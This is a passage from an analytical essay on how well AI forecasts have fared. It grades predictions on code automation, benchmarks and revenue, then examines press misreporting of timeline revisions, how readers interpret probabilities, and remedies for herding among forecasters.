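Another way to limit selection is to grade a complete set of one's own predictions. The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the year ahead and later marks them as hit, partial or miss. In 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, a clear miss. The writers commit to their predictions in advance, but they also grade them, and their prediction that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make a "meaningful dent" is open to interpretation.

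### Amodei's 90%

At a CFR event in March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (transcript in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) changed this to a claim that AI would be writing all code within twelve months.

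Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* made estimates for Anthropic a little over seven months after the prediction. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) collected figures from elsewhere.

| Reading of "90% of the code" | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
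| All code in the industry | About 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, and about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub in a study from January 2026 (Nolan) | Far too early |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | Around 50% (Redwood Research) | Too early |
| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | Around 90% (Redwood Research) | Right |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% (Redwood Research) | Perhaps right |

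Amodei later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research judged that the prediction had probably failed, and was more concerned that Amodei hadn't admitted it. The post also estimated how bad the miss was. If "three to six months" meant a median of about 4.5, Amodei was giving roughly a 65% chance by month six, and so 35% to what happened. A forecaster who had given 80% to that outcome would have beaten Amodei by

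log₂(0.80 / 0.35) = 1.2 bits.

A one-bit gap between two forecasts means that one gave twice as much probability as the other to what happened. The post's estimate of the gap was a little over one bit, which is a modest loss for one prediction.

Later graders still disagreed. *2025 in AI predictions* called the claim "false in the relevant sense" because a count of lines of code is not very informative. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that AI was writing 70–90% of the company's code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had saved the quotation for a year expecting to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei's only error was being too facile. Scoreboards have no category for what is probably the most accurate verdict, that Amodei was several months early about Anthropic and much further off about everyone else.

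### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

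*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone gave new individual forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

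By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

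| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% gives 1.67, which is hardly better. The four misses in the table are closer to one large error than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four.

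The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean energy. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Assuming that all technology advances faster than forecast, as AI did, would have made the hydrogen predictions even less accurate.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that such rules do well when, as here, many questions are about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was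 only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

An earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked the groups in a similar order. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

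Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts that 352 AI scientists made for 32 milestones in a 2016 survey and judged them "just right" overall. Most of the surprises came with the language models of 2022 and later.

### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast AI progress to the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results for 421 people, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Most worked in or studied AI. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

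| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' reference score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
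| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were much closer than those of the 2022 tournament's participants, although it had to look only a year ahead. It did worse on the last two questions in the table, expecting only about half the revenue that the companies reached and more than three times as much public concern as there was. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

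OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Forecasters seem to have overreacted slightly to the news, though some of the change may have occurred because mostly different people answered before and after.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70–87% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration, but on revenue only 58% did. Other AI forecasters have done worse. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about the coming years. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

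The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists how some of the project's staff ranked. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st of 413. Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Ajeya Cotra came third. Forecasts for 2026 closed in January, and the next results are due after the year ends.

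### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. He used published surveys, his own article and his answers as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
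| LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% at the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
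| AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

The last result is the solution OpenAI published that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

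Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Reading their "in six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Amodei's claim about code roughly fits this pattern, at least at Anthropic, where AI's share of the code had reached 70–90% after ten months.

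Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. The same progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to about 20%, but he had been expecting something more like 12%.

The groups can't be ranked by a common score because they didn't all answer the same questions. Company leaders make most of their predictions in interviews, and graders have to choose which ones count. Small benchmarks also add noise. Todd gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro where the Forecasting Research Institute had reported 33%, but the test has only 15 problems, so the difference is three problems.

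Timing also affects the grades, because Todd was grading many end-of-2026 forecasts in October. When a record can only rise, a forecast can be proved too low before the deadline, but not too high. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Grading early creates the reverse of the scoreboards' bias. It can't explain the whole pattern, because many results had already far exceeded the forecasts, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 tournament on questions that had fully resolved.

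### Overpromising and underestimation

Both pictures can be accurate because the famous claims tend to concern jobs or general intelligence, while the systematic sets consist largely of test scores and revenue. In *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, Wolfe (2026) quotes Altman as saying that his industry had been "roughly right on technological predictions" but "pretty wrong" on the social and economic effects. The economist David Autor suggested that AI executives had softened their tone because the job market was changing more slowly than they had expected or because frightening people was bad for business. Todd finds that most of the forecasters he reviewed correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

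Technology executives and members of forecasting panels also have different incentives. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, argues that executives have learned that bold predictions attract investors and carry no penalty. Panel members have no product to sell and lose points for exaggerating. Marcus's evidence against the executives included the Remote Labor Index, on which AI could do only 2.5% of a set of real freelance jobs. That figure was outdated by November 2026, because Anthropic had reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The executives had an incentive to exaggerate, but we can't tell from that how far off they were.

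Forecasters who grade their own predictions can make nearly any record look right. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is at least twice the six months he had allowed for AI to write 90% of code.

On the evidence so far, forecasters who followed AI closely and expected fast progress came closest on what AI systems can do, while those who expected ordinary economic life to continue for a while were more accurate about AI's effects. Some people, including Todd, held both views. Naam's finding that AI handles much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest would help explain how both could be right.

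### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. Grading forecasts for 2025 may therefore not help readers decide whom to believe about 2050.

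This is weaker evidence than it seems, because luck plays a large part in anyone's score on 38 questions, and noise hides correlations. Suppose the true correlation between skill and views on risk were 0.4, but only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected skill. The measured correlation would be about

0.4 × √0.1 = 0.13,

which a study of 169 people can't reliably tell from zero. Many of the questions were also about energy or weapons, and skill on those may say little about AI.

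The AI Digest survey avoids the second problem and found much the same. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted results on the AI research benchmarks almost equally well, and Epoch AI attributes the small gap to chance. The AI Futures Project notes that, since the group was about right on benchmarks, one might naively conclude that its median of 2030 is on track. The same reasoning would also support the later dates.

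Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. According to Epoch AI, this is how Lifland, whose dates are early, differs from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for a wait of several decades. Grading short-range forecasts can't settle such a dispute, but it can undermine a long-range forecast that depends on slow technical progress. A researcher who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in the 2050s should probably reconsider any other date based on the same view of AI.

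Tournament participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the result will be more informative. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the experts will have given nine times as much probability to what happened. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score only slightly better, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

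## How do readers and forecasters react to a moving forecast?

Most people hear about a revised forecast from a headline. In January 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, had pushed back its dates for advanced AI. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the revision of a "doom timeline". In Croatia, tportal's headline was *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?"), and in Bulgaria, Dnes.bg's was *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed").

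The new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity, as The Independent acknowledged further down in its article. The team had revised its dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder (AC) and superintelligence. The extinction date came from one ending of the *AI 2027* story, in which AI kills everyone in 2030.

### How large was the delay?

Several outlets reported that the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2034. Later that month, the AI Futures Project published its own record in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table compares the team's median forecasts for AGI with the dates the press reported. Like the team, it treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

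| Source | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years later |
| Press version | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

The press version compares two different statistics. The year 2027 was the team's mode, the most likely year, while 2034 came from running the new model with every input at its median. Forecasts of AI dates usually have a long tail of late years, which puts the mode well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. A journalist who reported the mode one year and the median the next would announce a four-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

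The 2034 result also came from Eli Lifland's inputs, which the team's website showed by default, but several articles presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It wrote to the publications it thought had made mistakes. According to a comment on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, only one replied, and it denied that its article had any errors.

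Even the correct medians leave out most of the forecast. Lifland's 80% range for AC in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so he still gave about a 10% chance of AC by mid-2027. His median for the coding milestone had moved about two years, within a range 58 years wide. In terms of probability, he gave about 50% in April 2025 to a superhuman coder by mid-2030, and linear interpolation between his published December dates gives about 35% for AC by then. The comparison is rough because AC is a slightly easier milestone, but a headline reporting a drop from 50% to 35% would have described the revision better than any of the actual headlines did.

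Reporters also had trouble explaining why the dates had moved. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a column on a Japanese trade site, was more careful than most and explained that the dates were representative values from a probability model and didn't mean AI would arrive in any particular month. But Isshiki attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, which would have led readers who believed the column to look for signs of the next revision in news about power supply. Most of the delay actually came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

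Old revisions also keep circulating. Voss (2026) reported the January revision in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* on 12 October, after the team had moved its dates earlier in both April and August. Voss wrote that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2034 in January, but it had moved from 2027 almost a year earlier, and the new median was December 2030.

The blogger W. F. Twyman, who had been frightened by *AI 2027*, writes in *The Good News* that the revisions to its forecast looked like quiet backpedalling and made the next eighteen months less worrying. Twyman then read the team's *AI 2040* and counted a further change in the forecast, from 2027 to 2040. But *AI 2040* is a policy proposal for handling AI through an international agreement, and the thirteen years are only the difference between the two titles.

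In November the headlines reversed. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in Defense One, reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The word "may" in the headline mattered, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters were divided on whether AI would match top experts at nearly everything before 2028, and their individual estimates ranged from 35% to 65%. Mother Jones gave readers more context, explaining that most people in the AI safety world still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away and that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

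Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and by November it was probably back near 2028. Someone who read only the headlines would think that the forecasters had put off the danger until the mid-2030s and then suddenly brought it forward to next year. His median had changed much more in earlier years, going from around 2070 in 2018 (inferred from a 30% chance by 2040) to 2027 by the end of 2022, according to the team's record.

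### What experiments show about reading probabilities

The best evidence on how the public reads forecasts comes from US elections. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes ran two main experiments for *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In the first, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. The researchers randomly showed each person that candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. The two figures came from the same imaginary polls. For example, an expected vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

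People who saw the chance of winning were about 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, of who would win. They also expected a much bigger victory. Those shown an 87% chance expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote on average, while those shown a 55% chance expected 56.5%. Some people confused the two measures. Of those shown only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave nearly the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

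In the second experiment, 1,171 people played a game for money over five rounds. Each player started with $15, joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw made-up figures for vote share and chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the stated chance was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even (95% interval 3.6 to 10.2). Players voted less whether their team looked sure to win or sure to lose.

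Changes in the stated vote share had no detectable effect on voting, but the shares varied only between 40% and 60%, which makes this result less informative. The estimated effects per percentage point were similar, at 0.13 for vote share and 0.17 for the chance of winning, though the vote share estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study does show that the chance of winning mattered more over the range that people usually see.

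Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight thought that the study should not have been published. He argued that it showed people are underconfident, presumably because respondents who saw an 87% chance put the candidate's chances at only 70%. Matt Grossman suggested that readers could underestimate the odds and still picture a landslide, for example by treating a 75% chance as 65%. Silver replied that the researchers had not tested this explanation.

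Another critic, Oleg Urminsky, had run similar experiments with a colleague. In one, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 thought the forecast gave her 60.5% of the vote, when it gave her 52.6%. He objected that vote shares also mislead people, because readers who see a small lead underestimate the leader's chances. His four studies that asked about voting found no significant effect on people's intention to vote (854 people, p = 0.13). Westwood's side replied that 93% of respondents in their own survey said they would vote, so a change would be hard to detect unless people had to give something up to vote.

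Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, reviewed the dispute and found that the two teams agreed about perception. He was unsure whether the effect could swing an election. He also pointed out that part of the difficulty is mathematical. A candidate with 52% in the polls and a standard error of 2 points has an 84% chance of winning, yet is also in what newspapers used to call a statistical dead heat. Even someone who understood probability perfectly would have to reconcile the two descriptions.

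### How far this carries over to AI dates

Readers formed different pictures of the same race depending on which summary they saw, and that finding probably does carry over to AI forecasts. A forecaster can describe the same beliefs as "median 2032", "35% by mid-2030" or "80% likely between 2027 and 2085", and someone who sees only the first may well take it for a due date. The journalists who mixed up a mode and a median made much the same mistake as the respondents who mixed up a vote share and a chance of winning.

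The finding about voting is harder to apply to AI forecasts, because voters face one decision on a known day, while someone reading about AI might be choosing a degree, a pension or a policy. The game suggests that people act when the outcome seems undecided. By analogy, they might neglect AI risk when the date looks either distant or too close for anyone to act. Twyman's relief fits the case of a distant date, but one blogger's reaction isn't much evidence, and none of these experiments used dates.

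Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the way a revision is presented changes how readers interpret it. They could show randomly chosen readers the same revision as a later median, as a lower chance by a fixed year, or as two complete curves, and ask how likely they think the event is by 2030. If the answers differed, dashboards could use the format that brought readers' answers closest to the forecaster's own probability.

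AI forecasts can also affect the events they predict. A commenter on Gelman's post argued that forecasters should allow for the effect of publishing their forecasts, and another replied that there might then be several valid forecasts. If an early date for advanced AI persuades governments to slow its development, the forecast will look wrong because people took it seriously. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, so its dates are not predictions of what will happen if somebody does.

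### One report and many revisions

Forecasters read one another's work closely. In November 2026, many of them read a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the estimate the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

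Like the AI Futures Project, Cotra argued that AI must be speeding up researchers much more than it speeds up total progress. If total progress is twice as fast, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the boost to labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allowed for new ideas becoming harder to find and settled on a boost of roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff had reported. If the gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

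Others changed their forecasts less. According to Croxton, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two conclusions that people often merge. He updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

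Davidson's second question depends on a loop with three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought and the third a bit stronger. The second was only slightly stronger, because a shortage of computers for experiments could still limit progress later. He argued that even a sceptic who doubts that AI caused the recent speedup can't dismiss the evidence. Unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which strengthens the third link. He thought the question could still go either way and that the AI Futures Project seemed more bullish than he was.

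It is tempting to count these revisions as a wave of evidence. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to full automation of AI research in 2027, and METR's report triples the odds. The reader should go to 43%. If the reader then hears that four forecasters have moved their dates earlier, and counts each move as another tripling, the odds become

0.25 × 3⁵ = 61,

or a 98% chance. The reader has now counted the same report five times.

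The forecasters' revisions aren't worthless to someone who has read the report. They may reveal a better interpretation of it, or knowledge that the reader lacks. But their errors overlap. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, then n forecasters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With five forecasters and a made-up correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. If METR's redacted evidence turned out to be misleading, most of November's revisions would be wrong together.

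The forecasters also influence one another directly. Cotra works at METR, though not on this project, and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the post. The AI Futures Project used a model of Davidson's as one of its methods. According to the project's record of past dates, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates. The record also shows that Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him. Mother Jones calls the AI safety field a small world and mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, another prominent forecaster who raised the alarm that month.

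Learning from well-informed colleagues is reasonable, and Lifland was unusually candid about it, but it makes agreement within the group weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who reached their views independently. Data from another company may be more useful than another opinion about Anthropic. OpenAI published its own study later in November and, on a measure similar to METR's main public one, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Forecasters who moved their dates earlier because of METR's report should have been willing to move them at least a little later because of OpenAI's.

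### Should they have moved sooner?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the new dates but complained that they came late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and a report released with an Anthropic model about six weeks earlier had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. He thought people who changed their forecasts a lot in November were making up for failing to update earlier, and he asked what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

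This is an informal statement of the martingale property. If forecasters expected METR to confirm what the companies were saying, they should have made most of the update beforehand. Kokotajlo did not expect it, since his own inputs implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup. So the complaint is that his expectation was unreasonable given what the companies had published.

Forecasters have good reason to wait, though, because AI companies benefit from seeming to advance quickly, which makes their statements weak evidence. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing a large speedup if it is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. The announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and should raise a forecaster's estimate from 20% to 27%. If an outside evaluator has an 80% chance of reporting the speedup if it is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, the report multiplies the odds by four and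 raises the estimate from 27% to 60%. Most of the change should come after the outside report, but ignoring the company's announcement and staying at 20% would still be a mistake.

METR's measurement was only partly independent, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of evidence. It used Anthropic's data, and Anthropic chose what the public could see. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require recusal in such cases. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time.

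Mowshowitz's forecast was more cautious than the complaint might suggest. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas all the AI Futures Project's authors thought it likely. It is consistent to think that others updated too late and have now updated too far.

### Incentives when nobody keeps score

A forecaster who predicts AGI in the 2050s may never be scored on it. Election forecasting has a milder version of this problem. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) reports an argument by the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood that presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters are skilled. Only about 25 presidential elections take place in a century, and AGI will arrive at most once.

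By contrast, forecasters get attention as soon as they publish. Gelman argues that election forecasters have an incentive to keep changing their numbers so that they always have news to present. Anyone who publishes regular updates on AI could have the same incentive, though forecasters also have a reason to avoid large changes, because they then have to explain them. Nobody can tell from a published date which pressure was stronger.

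A visible crowd forecast also tempts people to copy it. Someone who knows nothing about a question can enter the median and get roughly the crowd's score. On ForecastBench, most forecasters would have done better by copying the market price. But copying can make the crowd forecast slower to respond to news. Suppose ten people think about a question independently and ninety copy their median. When news arrives and the original ten update, the median stays where it was until the copiers return. On a platform that gives recent forecasts more weight, the copies, being newer, may even count for more than the originals.

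Copying can also spread mistakes. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Traders may have been reacting to the same early results, but little else was happening at the time. If they were following the forecast, the market's agreement with it could have falsely reassured anyone who compared the two.

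### Remedies

Platforms can hide the crowd's forecast at first, as Metaculus does for a while after a question opens. This keeps early forecasts independent, but not later ones. A platform could also ask every newcomer for a forecast before showing the median, then publish the median of these blind forecasts beside the ordinary one. A gap between the two would show how much people change their answers after seeing the crowd's forecast.

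The evidence for hiding forecasters' estimates from one another is indirect. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's study worked alone and did well, while entrants in Good Judgment's 2021 challenge could see one another's forecasts and agreed more closely after revising. The two projects differed in many other ways, and seeing other people's reasoning can correct mistakes as well as spread them. Hiding estimates does little for prominent AI forecasters, who publish under their own names and read one another's posts. They could still write down their own estimates before they discuss a new report.

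Organisers can also ask short-term indicator questions, which resolve soon and bear on the distant one. The answer to a good indicator question would move the long-range forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to an AI milestone by 2035 and would go to 60% or 20%, with equal probability, depending on next year's result. The forecaster's uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), is 0.24, and the expected squared move is 0.2² = 0.04, so the indicator should remove about a sixth of the uncertainty on average. If the result would move the forecast only to 42% or 38%, the indicator should remove only about 1/600 of it. Many benchmark questions are probably closer to the second case.

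The speedup at Anthropic was a strong indicator, since it led several forecasters to change their dates by a year or more. But the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found almost no link between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their long-range views. Indicator questions can therefore keep forecasters attentive, but they don't settle whose long-range forecast to believe. They work better if forecasters state in advance how each answer would change their long-range dates.

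A third remedy is to score forecasters against what others will say later, which gives them feedback within months. If a forecaster reports q and the later group estimate is F, the penalty is (q − F)². The forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting their expected value of F. If the later group is rational and knows at least as much as the forecaster does now, that value equals the forecaster's honest probability, by the martingale property.

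If the group is biased, the method rewards predicting the bias. Someone who believes the probability is 30% but expects the group to say 50% next year scores best by reporting 50%. In the worst case, everyone settles on 80% for no reason and gets a perfect score. Someone who gave early dates in August 2026 would have scored well against the AI Futures Project's November estimates, and would keep those points even if METR's reading of the speedup turned out to be wrong.

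Organisers can reduce this risk by using a separate group as the standard, choosing its members for their record on resolved questions, and keeping the two groups from seeing each other's answers. They can also test the method on questions that resolve within a year. To do this, they would score some forecasters against outcomes and others against later estimates, then compare the accuracy of the two sets of forecasters. Good results would be encouraging for forecasts of AI dates, but the standard group for a 2050 question would have no record on questions that take that long to resolve.
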